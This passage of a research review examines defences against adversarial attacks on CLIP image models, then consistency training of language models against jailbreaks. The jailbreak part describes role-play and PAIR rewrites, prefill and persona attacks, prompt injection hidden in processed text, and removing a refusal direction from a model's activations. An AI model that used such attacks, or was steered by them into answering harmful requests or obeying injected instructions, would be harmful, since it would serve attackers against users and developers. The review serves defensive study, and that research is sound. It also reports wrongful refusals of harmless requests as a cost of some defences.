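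Most of the improvement over TTC came from the views. Adding only the text target raised accuracy from 39.2% to 39.8%, adding only the views raised it to 48.0%, and adding both gave 51.7%. The noise in the views has a standard deviation of 6/255, six times the smaller attack budget. Some of the gain may therefore come from noise disrupting a finely tuned attack, whether or not the views agree.

### A trained loop between image and text

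*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a partly overlapping team, combines feedback with adversarial training. The method, CLBP, freezes both CLIP encoders and trains two small networks that pass information between the encoders.

The loop starts from generic class texts, which an attack on the image can't alter. One network converts the texts' embeddings into extra inputs for the image encoder. The other uses the resulting image embedding to adjust the class texts to the image. The image encoder runs again with inputs based on the adjusted texts. CLBP does this for 32 random views of the image and gives more weight to views whose embeddings resemble those of their nearest neighbours.

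The team prove that the loop settles on a single answer if each pass shrinks differences between embeddings by a factor q below 1. In that case, a change δ to the image moves the final embedding by at most

$$\frac{L_x}{1-q}\lVert\delta\rVert$$

where L_x limits how much the image encoder amplifies the change when the texts stay fixed. They measured q at about 0.0001, which makes the bound almost exactly L_x‖δ‖. The loop therefore adds almost nothing to the attack's effect, but the bound gives no reason to expect it to remove any.

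With such a small q, repeating the loop also hardly moves the image embedding. On DTD, a set of texture photographs, the embedding began within about 0.000002 of its final position. The first update still raised accuracy under attack from 38.5% to 54.5%, so the benefit must have come almost entirely from adjusting the texts. In a separate comparison, running the two networks in a closed loop instead of once in sequence added less than one percentage point on each of two datasets.

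#### New searches and larger budgets

CLBP trains on two-step PGD at 1/255. The natural baselines are adversarially trained prompts, which also add a few learned inputs to a frozen CLIP but use the same ones for every image. The table compares CLBP with the best of these baselines in each test. The first row covers models trained on ImageNet and tested on ten datasets, including ImageNet. The second row covers models trained on 16 images per class from each test dataset.

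| Test | New since training | CLBP | Best adversarially trained prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten datasets, 10-step PGD, 1/255 | More steps | 52.8% | 24.4% |
| Eleven datasets, 100-step PGD, 1/255 | More steps | 65.1% | 34.6% |
| OxfordPets, AutoAttack parts, 1/255 | Search method | 78.6% | 30.2% |
| OxfordPets, AutoAttack parts, 2/255 | Search method and budget | 75.2% | 22.8% |
| OxfordPets, AutoAttack parts, 4/255 | Search method and budget | 68.9% | 12.3% |
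| DTD, AutoAttack parts, 1/255 | Search method | 39.0% | 14.3% |
| DTD, AutoAttack parts, 2/255 | Search method and budget | 36.4% | 12.9% |
| DTD, AutoAttack parts, 4/255 | Search method and budget | 31.9% | 10.5% |

The AutoAttack tests used only its two improved versions of PGD and left out the gradient-free Square Attack. Every attack in the table makes small pixel changes limited by the L-infinity norm, so the large gains are against new search methods and budgets within the attack family used in training.

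#### What happened when the attack followed the random views

The team say their attacker knows every component and targets the full pipeline. Because the views are random, they also tested EOT-PGD, which averages gradients over random draws, as in the tests of OPL. EOT-PGD was far more effective.

Under 100-step PGD at 1/255, the version of CLBP trained on 16 images per class kept 57.6% accuracy on DTD and 92.0% on Caltech101, a set of object photographs. EOT-PGD lowered its accuracy to 22.9% and 68.6% with one draw per step, and to 19.3% and 60.4% with four. FAP, one of the adversarially trained prompt methods, kept 31.3% and 67.3% under ordinary 100-step PGD, which already attacks its whole system because its prompts are static. A stronger attack would probably lower FAP's scores somewhat, but on these figures CLBP no longer leads.

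The ImageNet-trained version did better, keeping 28.7% accuracy on DTD and 73.1% on Caltech101 under EOT-PGD with four draws. The best prompt baselines kept 19.5% and 66.9% under ten-step PGD. EOT-PGD reduced the version's lead over them from about 20 points on each dataset to nine on DTD and six on Caltech101.

Liu and colleagues conclude that CLBP's advantage does not come from uninformative gradients, because CLBP still beat R-TPT, another test-time defence, under EOT-PGD. But R-TPT also relies on random views, so this result does not show that CLBP improves on static adversarial training.

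Even the lower figures may be too high. Four draws is far fewer than the 200 that Croce and colleagues used against a randomised purifier. Restarting ordinary PGD eight times also cut accuracy from 57.6% to 37.8% on DTD and from 85.2% to 54.9% on OxfordPets. At 4/255 on DTD, CLBP kept only 10.3% with one view but about 47% with four or more. Most of its measured robustness therefore depended on using multiple views, which is the part of the system that is hardest to attack with PGD.

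### Matching the correction to the attack

A defender doesn't know how large an attacker's changes will be. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) tested earlier defences on 12 datasets with ten-step PGD and found that most lost much of their accuracy as the limit on the attacker's changes rose from 1/255 to 16/255. TTC's accuracy fell from 32.4% to 5.5%. AOM, which moves an image's embedding towards the average embedding of several noisy copies, fell from 55.9% to 13.3%. Adversarially trained versions of CLIP fell to almost zero.

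The team attribute the decline in test-time defences to corrections of fixed strength, which are too weak for large attacks or too strong for small ones. ReACT-CLIP estimates the necessary strength by adding weak noise and then stronger noise to the image, and measuring how far the embedding moves each time:

$$r=\frac{d_{\text{high}}-d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}},\qquad \sigma=0.03+0.042\,r$$

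If the embedding moves 0.2 under weak noise and 0.5 under stronger noise, r is 1.5 and σ is 0.093. The system then averages the embeddings of ten copies with noise of size σ, and moves the original embedding towards that average by twice the distance between them. It applies this correction only if the sum of r and a measure of how much a mild alteration changes the predicted probabilities is at least 0.7.

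ReACT-CLIP had 58.5% accuracy at an attack budget of 1/255 and 59.8% at 16/255. The same kind of correction with a fixed noise level and a weaker push had 10.6% accuracy at the larger budget. But the team had calibrated ReACT-CLIP's formula for the noise level σ using ten-step PGD at 1, 4, 8 and 16/255 on one of the 12 test datasets, so neither budget was new. The defence also remained stable at the new budgets of 24/255 and 32/255, and under other attacks such as AutoAttack.

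Drift gating uses a similar signal to decide whether to correct an image. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found in *Beyond False Stability* that weak noise moves the embeddings of attacked images less than those of unaltered ones, which is the pattern TTC relies on, but strong noise moves them more. Their gate adds strong noise once and runs the chosen defence only if the embedding moves by more than 0.85.

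Adding the gate to TTC mainly protects accuracy on unaltered images. Averaged over eight datasets, it raised that accuracy from 61.7% to 73.2% and left accuracy under 100-step PGD at 4/255 almost unchanged, at 69.6%. The gate's threshold was chosen on the same eight datasets under the same attack, although the gate also helped on ImageNet and four variants of it.

### Attacks made for an undefended model

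Malik and colleagues state in both papers that they generated their attacks against undefended CLIP. According to the ReACT-CLIP paper, TTC, AOM and several other defences were also developed on the assumption that the attacker targets the undefended model. Liu and colleagues describe the attacks in their SCC experiments as "white-box and adaptive", but they also give the attacker no access to the test-time operations.

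The justification for these tests is that attackers can download CLIP but may not know what a particular user has added to it, which is plausible for some systems. However, the tests therefore rely on transfer attacks, which Croce and colleagues showed in 2022 can greatly overstate the robustness of test-time defences. Using transfer attacks also biases comparisons with adversarially trained models, as the first-pass attack on CNN-F did.

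Results in these papers show that such attacks are fragile. In the drift-gating experiments, PGD reduced an undefended CLIP model to 0.01% accuracy. Adding strong random noise to every image, without any feedback, raised accuracy to 60.5%.

Some defences were more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones. Without its usual threshold for deciding when to act, TTC scored 70.9% under attack and 21.3% on unaltered images. An attacker can leave an image unaltered, so this version's true robust accuracy was at most 21.3%. SCC had the same problem on PCAM, a collection of tissue images, where it scored 70.0% under attack and 54.4% on unaltered images.

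Malik and colleagues identify one cause, which they call label leakage. The attacker uses the correct label to decide which way to push an image. If CLIP had already misclassified the image, a correction that reverses the push can move it into the right class, and the defence gets credit for an image CLIP got wrong before the attack. For ReACT-CLIP they therefore attacked only images CLIP had classified correctly.

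The problem of an uninformed attacker remains. On nine datasets, ReACT-CLIP kept 59.0% accuracy under 100-step PGD at 1/255 but 64.3% at 16/255. Any perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so the true accuracy at 16/255 is at most 59.0%. The defence recognised larger attacks on CLIP more easily, and an informed attacker would avoid making attacks that are easier to recognise.

Such an attacker could search for images that fool CLIP while keeping the gate's score below its threshold, so the defence would not activate. At 1/255, ReACT-CLIP's gate already missed about 7% of attacked images that weren't designed to evade it. In the drift-gating experiments, the difference in movement between attacked and unaltered images also largely disappeared in adversarially trained versions of CLIP. Large movement under noise is therefore not a general property of adversarial images, and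 a defence that depends on it needs testing against attacks designed to suppress it.

| Method | Attacks used in training or tuning | What was new in the test | Did the attacker know of the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCC | None in training; settings chosen partly by accuracy under attack | No attack family was used in training; tests used PGD and Carlini–Wagner | No |
| CLBP | Two-step PGD, 1/255 | Search methods; budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 | Yes, according to the team; EOT-PGD was much stronger than the main attacks |
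| ReACT-CLIP | Ten-step PGD at 1, 4, 8 and 16/255, for calibration | Search methods; budgets of 24/255 and 32/255 | No |
| Drift gating | 100-step PGD, 4/255, for choosing the threshold | Search methods; budget of 8/255 | No |

CLBP's EOT-PGD test is the only one of these that clearly accounts for the defence's random views, and it covers just two datasets. The robust accuracies reported for all four methods come from L-infinity attacks, and the CLBP paper leaves patches and physical changes to future work. Malik, Naseer and Khan used geometric and colour changes as alternatives to noise for detecting attacks, not as attacks. An attack that bends or recolours an image might not leave it in the same kind of stable region, so the noise and the gate may not work as well against such attacks.

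## Consistency training of language models against unseen jailbreaks

Since 2025, several teams have used consistency training to protect language models against jailbreaks. This training produces a static model, unlike most of the vision-language defences.

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model fulfil a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. The attacker may present the request as fiction, give the model a role to play, or hide the request in a long list of harmless ones. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers harmfully. Another language model usually judges the answers. A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%, so a fair test also counts wrongful refusals, where the model declines a harmless request. These are the counterpart of the accuracy that a defended image classifier loses on unaltered images.

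### The plain answer as the training target

Models often respond badly to a disguised version of a prompt they otherwise handle well. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use a model's response to the plain prompt as the training target for the disguised, or "wrapped", version. In one harmless example, the plain prompt asks "What is 2 + 2?" with the options (A) 4 and (B) 5, and the wrapped prompt first mentions that a maths expert usually answers (B). For jailbreaks, the plain prompt is a harmful request that the model refuses, and the wrapped prompt is a jailbreak built around the same request.

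Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the model's output. The model first answers the plain prompt p, and developers then fine-tune it to give the same answer y to the wrapped prompt p̃:

$$L_{\text{BCT}}=-\sum_t \log p_\theta\big(y_t\mid \tilde p,\,y_{<t}\big),\qquad y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid p)$$

Here θ₀ denotes the parameters before training, and y_t is one token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. Suppose the model gives "(A)" a probability of 90% after the plain question but only 40% after the wrapped one. The loss for that token is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. If training restores the probability to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.11.

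Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal state instead:

$$L_{\text{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde p)-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

The vector h holds the activations at token t after layer l. If two of these activations are (0.2, 0.5) for the plain prompt and (0.6, 0.2) for the wrapped one, they contribute 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25 to the loss. The plain values stay fixed, so training changes only the wrapped ones. The two prompts differ in length, so ACT compares only the tokens that both end with. In the arithmetic example, those tokens include the whole question. When a jailbreak rewords the request completely, the prompts share only the few markers that come just before the model's reply.

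Irpan and colleagues first checked that matching activations could work. They had Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, process wrapped questions and overwrote its activations with those from the plain versions. The model then resisted the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

Neither loss includes the correct answer. If the model answers the plain prompt badly, training teaches it to answer the wrapped prompt just as badly, which is the same weakness as in the shoe-and-bag example. For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only requests that the model refused in plain form but answered when wrapped.

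### A test that mixes seen and unseen jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model. They took harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and disguised them with role-play, text added before or after the request, and long lists of harmless requests. After filtering, each model had 830 to 1,330 training examples.

The tests used 1,068 jailbreak prompts based on ClearHarm, which is another set of harmful requests, and 2,040 from WildguardTest. To measure wrongful refusals, the team used harmless requests that look harmful, 86 from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak. They compared BCT and ACT with two other methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer the model gave to the jailbreak. "Stale" fine-tuning resembles BCT but uses responses from an older model.

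| Model and training | ClearHarm, attack success | WildguardTest, attack success | XSTest, wrongly refused | WildJailbreak, wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 67.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 16.3% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stale | 11.2% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 12.5% |
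| Gemma 3 27B, none | 76.4% | 55.5% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 7.0% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, DPO | 5.6% | 14.1% | 14.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, stale | 6.1% | 17.4% | 16.7% | 30.1% |

BCT blocked far more jailbreaks than ACT on both models, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash it also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Those prompts are deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. The test sets are small, so the 95% confidence interval for that refusal rate is wide, from about 18% to 36%. Irpan and colleagues selected each model by a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and some milder BCT settings produced fewer refusals but a smaller gain in safety.

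The tests mixed jailbreaks that appeared in training with others that didn't, and the paper gives no separate result for the unseen ones. The overall success rates still limit how often the unseen ones could have worked. On ClearHarm, 2.9% of attacks succeeded against the BCT-trained Gemini model. If half the test prompts used unseen jailbreaks, at most 5.8% of those could have succeeded, but if only a tenth used them, the rate could have been as high as 29%. For Gemma 3 4B, where 33.7% of attacks still succeeded after BCT, the same calculation puts almost no limit on the rate. The experiment is good evidence that BCT works on a broad mixture of jailbreaks, but it can't show how well BCT works on a new attack family.

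### New requests and a trained attacker

Two later studies drew their training jailbreaks from one family. In PAIR, an automated method, one language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request as role-play or an invented scenario until the target model complies.

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained on 100 HarmBench requests with PAIR rewrites and tested on 100 other HarmBench requests rewritten the same way. They confirm that they included no other style of attack. The test therefore measures generalisation to new harmful requests, but not to new types of attack.

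Their method, OPCT, changes where the training answers come from. BCT collects its answers once, before training starts. In OPCT, the model being trained (the student) writes a new answer to the wrapped prompt at every step, and a frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) scores that answer as a response to the plain prompt. The penalty for each token is:

$$\delta_t=\log \pi_\theta\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde p\big)-\log \pi_T\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},p\big)$$

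Here π_θ is the student's probability and π_T is the teacher's. In the arithmetic example, suppose the student gives "(B)" a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 10%. If the student writes "(B)", the penalty is ln 6, or about 1.8, and training makes that answer less likely. If it writes "(A)", which has a probability of 40% under the student and 90% under the teacher, the penalty is about −0.8 and training makes that answer more likely. The student therefore gets feedback on the mistakes it currently makes, whereas BCT only shows it good answers.

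BCT and OPCT both cut the success rate of the fixed PAIR prompts from between 32% and 38% to at most 4.1% on all three models tested. To make the test harder, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model. The attacker is a language model that reads the target's replies and scores, then revises its prompt. It gets 40 attempts per request, and the attack counts as successful if any attempt works.

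*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares BCT with ACT against nearly the same attacker, using five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each model was trained on about 100 PAIR pairs and 100 harmless instructions. The table gives the share of requests on which the trained attacker succeeded at least once.

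| Study and model | No defence | BCT | ACT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | not tested | 0.0% |
| Han and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | not tested | 1.2% |
| Han and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | not tested | 0.0% |
| Shah and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | not tested |
| Shah and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | not tested |
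| Shah and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 1% | 1% | not tested |
| Shah and colleagues, Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | not tested |
| Shah and colleagues, Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | not tested |

These are large improvements under an adaptive attack, a kind of test that many of the image defences never faced before publication. But the attacker started from PAIR examples and was not rewarded for leaving that style, so its attacks probably belonged to much the same family, even though the search method and the requests were new. The attacker also had no access to gradients, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with such access might succeed.

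#### How the comparisons depend on training details

The 0.0% attack success rate for BCT on gpt-oss-20b is misleading. The model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, fell from 62.6% to 3.5%, far below random guessing, and a model that damaged can hardly give useful instructions for causing harm. BCT does not always do this much damage. When Shah and colleagues applied it to the same model with harmless instructions mixed in, attack success was 1% and accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 83.1% to 80.7%.

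OPCT avoided that collapse, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 57.1% to 37.9% on GPQA and from 80.8% to 59.2% on a set of mathematics problems. For both Qwen models, OPCT sampled eight answers per prompt at each step, while BCT used one stored answer, and OPCT's learning rate was a tenth of BCT's. Training the three OPCT models for jailbreaks took about 16 hours in total, compared with about 20 minutes for the three BCT models. The results therefore support OPCT's recipe as a whole but don't isolate the benefit of using the model's current answers.

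The paper also gives conflicting figures for the average share of requests on which BCT withstood the trained attacker. The results table, used above, implies 90%, the abstract gives 87%, and the discussion of the results implies 95%. OPCT does better than all three figures, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

Shah and colleagues found that ACT beats BCT, which reverses the earlier result on Gemma and Gemini. They argue that reasoning changes what BCT learns, because BCT trains the model to reproduce a long chain of thought as well as a refusal, while ACT acts on about six tokens just before the reasoning begins. ACT also lowered MMLU accuracy more, by 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for BCT. MMLU doesn't measure wrongful refusals, so part of ACT's lead could come from refusing more often.

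### Attack families that training left out

Shah and colleagues ran one test further from the training data, which had included only disguised prompts, not tampered reasoning. They replaced the defended model's chain of thought with one in which the undefended model had reasoned its way to complying. The ACT-trained models still refused at least 98% of the time on all five architectures, while BCT-trained models complied on most of them. On Qwen3-8B, the team also supplied the first sentence of a harmful answer, and the ACT-trained model refused all 82 prompts.

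This is the best evidence in these studies that consistency training can protect against a kind of attack absent from its training. However, the prompts were familiar jailbreaks, and the inserted reasoning came from the undefended model, so nobody had optimised it against ACT.

Shah and colleagues suggest that ACT settles the decision to refuse before reasoning starts. They found that training shifted the activations roughly along a single direction. Adding this direction to the undefended Qwen3-8B made it refuse, and subtracting it from the defended model made it comply with most jailbreaks. Anyone who can edit the activations of a downloaded model could therefore remove the defence. An attacker with gradients might also find prompts that push the activations against this direction, so the missing gradient-based test matters more.

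#### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in text the model has been asked to process, such as a web page. Shah and colleagues trained on two simple kinds of injection and tested on SEP, a benchmark not used in training, which places the instruction at the start, middle or end of the text. On Qwen3-8B, attack success fell from 73.9% to 2.7% with ACT and 4.0% with BCT. On Phi-4-reasoning, it fell from 96.5% to 31.7% with ACT and 45.2% with BCT.

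Attacks succeeded far more often when the attacker was trained. On another benchmark, AlpacaFarm, fixed injections succeeded against Qwen3-8B only 0.7% of the time after ACT and 2.5% after BCT. An attacker trained on each defended model, with eight attempts per example, succeeded on 59.3% of examples after ACT and 94.4% after BCT. More attempts account for some of the increase, but a rise from 2.5% to 94.4% means BCT mostly taught the model to resist the fixed attacks. Against Gemma-4-E4B, the trained attacker succeeded more than 96% of the time whichever method the developers had used.

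#### Prefilled answers, personas and long conversations

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compared four places in the network at which to enforce consistency. Besides BCT and ACT, they introduced AttCT, which matches how strongly each token draws on earlier tokens, and MLPCT, which matches activations inside the network's feed-forward layers. They trained separately against each of several threats, three of which differ clearly from a disguised request:

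- In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, so that the model continues as though it had already agreed.
- In a persona attack, the attacker supplies harmless facts about a notorious figure, and the model begins to answer as that figure.
- In the multi-turn test, a user rejects every answer for 20 turns, and the model's replies increasingly read as distressed. It involves no harmful request but tests whether pressure that builds up over a conversation changes the model's behaviour.

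| Test | No defence | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra compliance caused by prefill, Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 0% | 50% | 46% | 0% (combined with BCT) |
| Extra compliance caused by prefill, Gemma 3 27B | 36% | 0% | 80% | 36% | 0% (combined with BCT) |
| Harmful personas adopted | 93% | 0% | 39% | 49% | 0% |
| Highly distressed replies at turn 20, everyday prompts | 62.4% | 0.0% | 89.6% | 84.8% | 88.8% |

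BCT does better under prefill because it compares the model's predictions during the prefill, where the attack has its effect. ACT and AttCT compare activations on the prompt. A token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so the prompt's activations are identical with and without the prefill that follows it. This leaves no difference for ACT and AttCT to correct, which makes ACT's increase from 36% to 80% on Gemma hard to explain.

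The prefill test used 50 new pairs of requests and prefills, but training had already included attacks of the same family, so the test only measured generalisation to new wording. None of the 50 attacks succeeded, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The BCT data included a small share of ready-made refusals from another dataset, so the model's own answers weren't its only source of correction.

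In the persona test, training used facts about one harmful figure, and the evaluation covered 44 figures, 43 of them new. BCT stopped the model from adopting any of the personas. Training on a benign figure worked just as well, so the model had apparently learned to ignore biographical context in general. MLPCT also stopped the model from adopting any persona, but when the facts described benign figures, it lowered the judge's average score for the model's values from 90 to 60 out of 100.

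The multi-turn result suggests that matching activations is the wrong choice when most of a prompt's tokens have no counterpart in a plain version. A disguised request can be compared with its plain version token by token, but a conversation with 20 rejections cannot, so the target activations are poorly defined. BCT avoids this problem because it needs only a calm answer for the model to imitate.

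#### Training on one threat and testing on another

Most of the tests above used the same attack family for training and testing. Gautam and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 27B models trained on one threat against the others. After BCT on jailbreaks, the extra compliance caused by prefills, an attack family new to this model, fell from 52% to 34% on ClearHarm prompts.

This drop may have little to do with jailbreaks, though. MLPCT training on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer, lowered the figure to 34% as well, and BCT training on repeated rejection lowered it to 40%. Several kinds of fine-tuning might make a model less likely to follow a prefill. A version trained on ordinary instructions would be the natural control.

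The paper contradicts itself on transfer in the other direction, from repeated rejection to jailbreaks. After BCT on repeated rejection, one measure on ClearHarm rose from 0.49 to 0.87. The main text describes this measure as attack success and the rise as evidence that the training made jailbreaks much easier. The appendix describes the same numbers as the share of harmful prompts refused, and the rise as a large safety gain. BCT on jailbreaks themselves barely changed the measure, from 0.49 to 0.51.

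Persona attacks on the model trained with BCT on repeated rejection give a clearer warning that a benefit can turn into harm when the attack moves to a different place in the prompt. The model's average score for acceptable values rose from 52.6 to 62.5 when the biographical facts came before the question, but fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when the same kind of facts came after it. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to cooperate calmly and treated the later facts as an instruction to play a role.

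### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training of a language model has the same min-max form as for images, except that the attacker searches for the most damaging disguise. Searching over text is slow because words can't change by small amounts. Latent adversarial training avoids this by letting the attacker alter the model's activations h(p) directly, within a budget ε, while the developer trains the model to give the right response y, such as a refusal:

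$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(p,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(\theta,\,h(p)+\delta,\,y\big)\Big]$$

Latent adversarial training gives a different reason to expect protection against new families of jailbreaks. Unlike ACT, which needs example jailbreaks to learn to undo their effect on the activations, it needs no examples. In principle, it covers every jailbreak whose effect on the activations stays within the budget ε, whatever the wording. However, a new jailbreak may move the activations further than that.

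BCT can overlap with adversarial training. PAIR searches for prompts that make the model fail, so a developer who uses PAIR prompts for BCT is training on adversarial inputs. But BCT takes its targets from the model's own answers, and it usually uses a set of attacks chosen before training instead of searching for new ones as the model improves.

Irpan and colleagues' stale fine-tuning helps test the first difference, because it trains on jailbreaks with refusals written by another model. On Gemma 3 4B, 33.7% of the ClearHarm attacks succeeded after BCT and only 3.9% after stale fine-tuning, although the stale version refused more harmless WildJailbreak prompts (18.1% compared with 7.6%). On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT blocked more attacks and refused more harmless prompts. Because BCT did not consistently block more attacks, much of the protection seems to come from practising refusal on disguised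 requests, whoever wrote the refusals, rather than from the model agreeing with itself. Training on the model's own answers still has a practical advantage, because developers can regenerate them whenever their policy changes.

These studies include no comparable test of the second difference. Irpan and colleagues describe latent adversarial training as related work but did not run it as a baseline. Han and colleagues compared OPCT only with BCT and similar fine-tuning. Shah and colleagues compared ACT with an outside training method, SecAlign, which teaches a model to prefer the answer to the user's instruction over the answer to an injected one. On Qwen3-8B, injections from SEP succeeded 49.9% of the time after SecAlign and 2.7% after ACT. But Shah and colleagues caution that SecAlign was not designed for reasoning models, and the result concerns prompt injection, not jailbreaks.

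Figures from separate papers cannot replace a direct comparison either. Han and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both applied BCT to Qwen3-8B, trained on about 100 PAIR pairs and used almost the same attacker, but they reported attack success rates of 12% and 30% respectively. They used different judges, and Han and colleagues counted an attack as successful if its harmfulness score was at least 0.75, while Shah and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5. Since results for the same method and model differed by 18 points between two such similar studies, a figure for latent adversarial training from a third could not show which approach is better.

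A direct comparison would train one model in several ways on the same role-play jailbreaks, with equal computation and the same harmless examples. It would exclude prefills, personas and injections from training, then train a separate attacker, with access to gradients, against each defended model. It would also compare the methods at equal rates of wrongful refusal. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate was on average 32 percentage points lower with BCT than with ACT, but the share of harmless requests answered was also 13 points lower, so which method looks better could depend on which error matters more to the developer.
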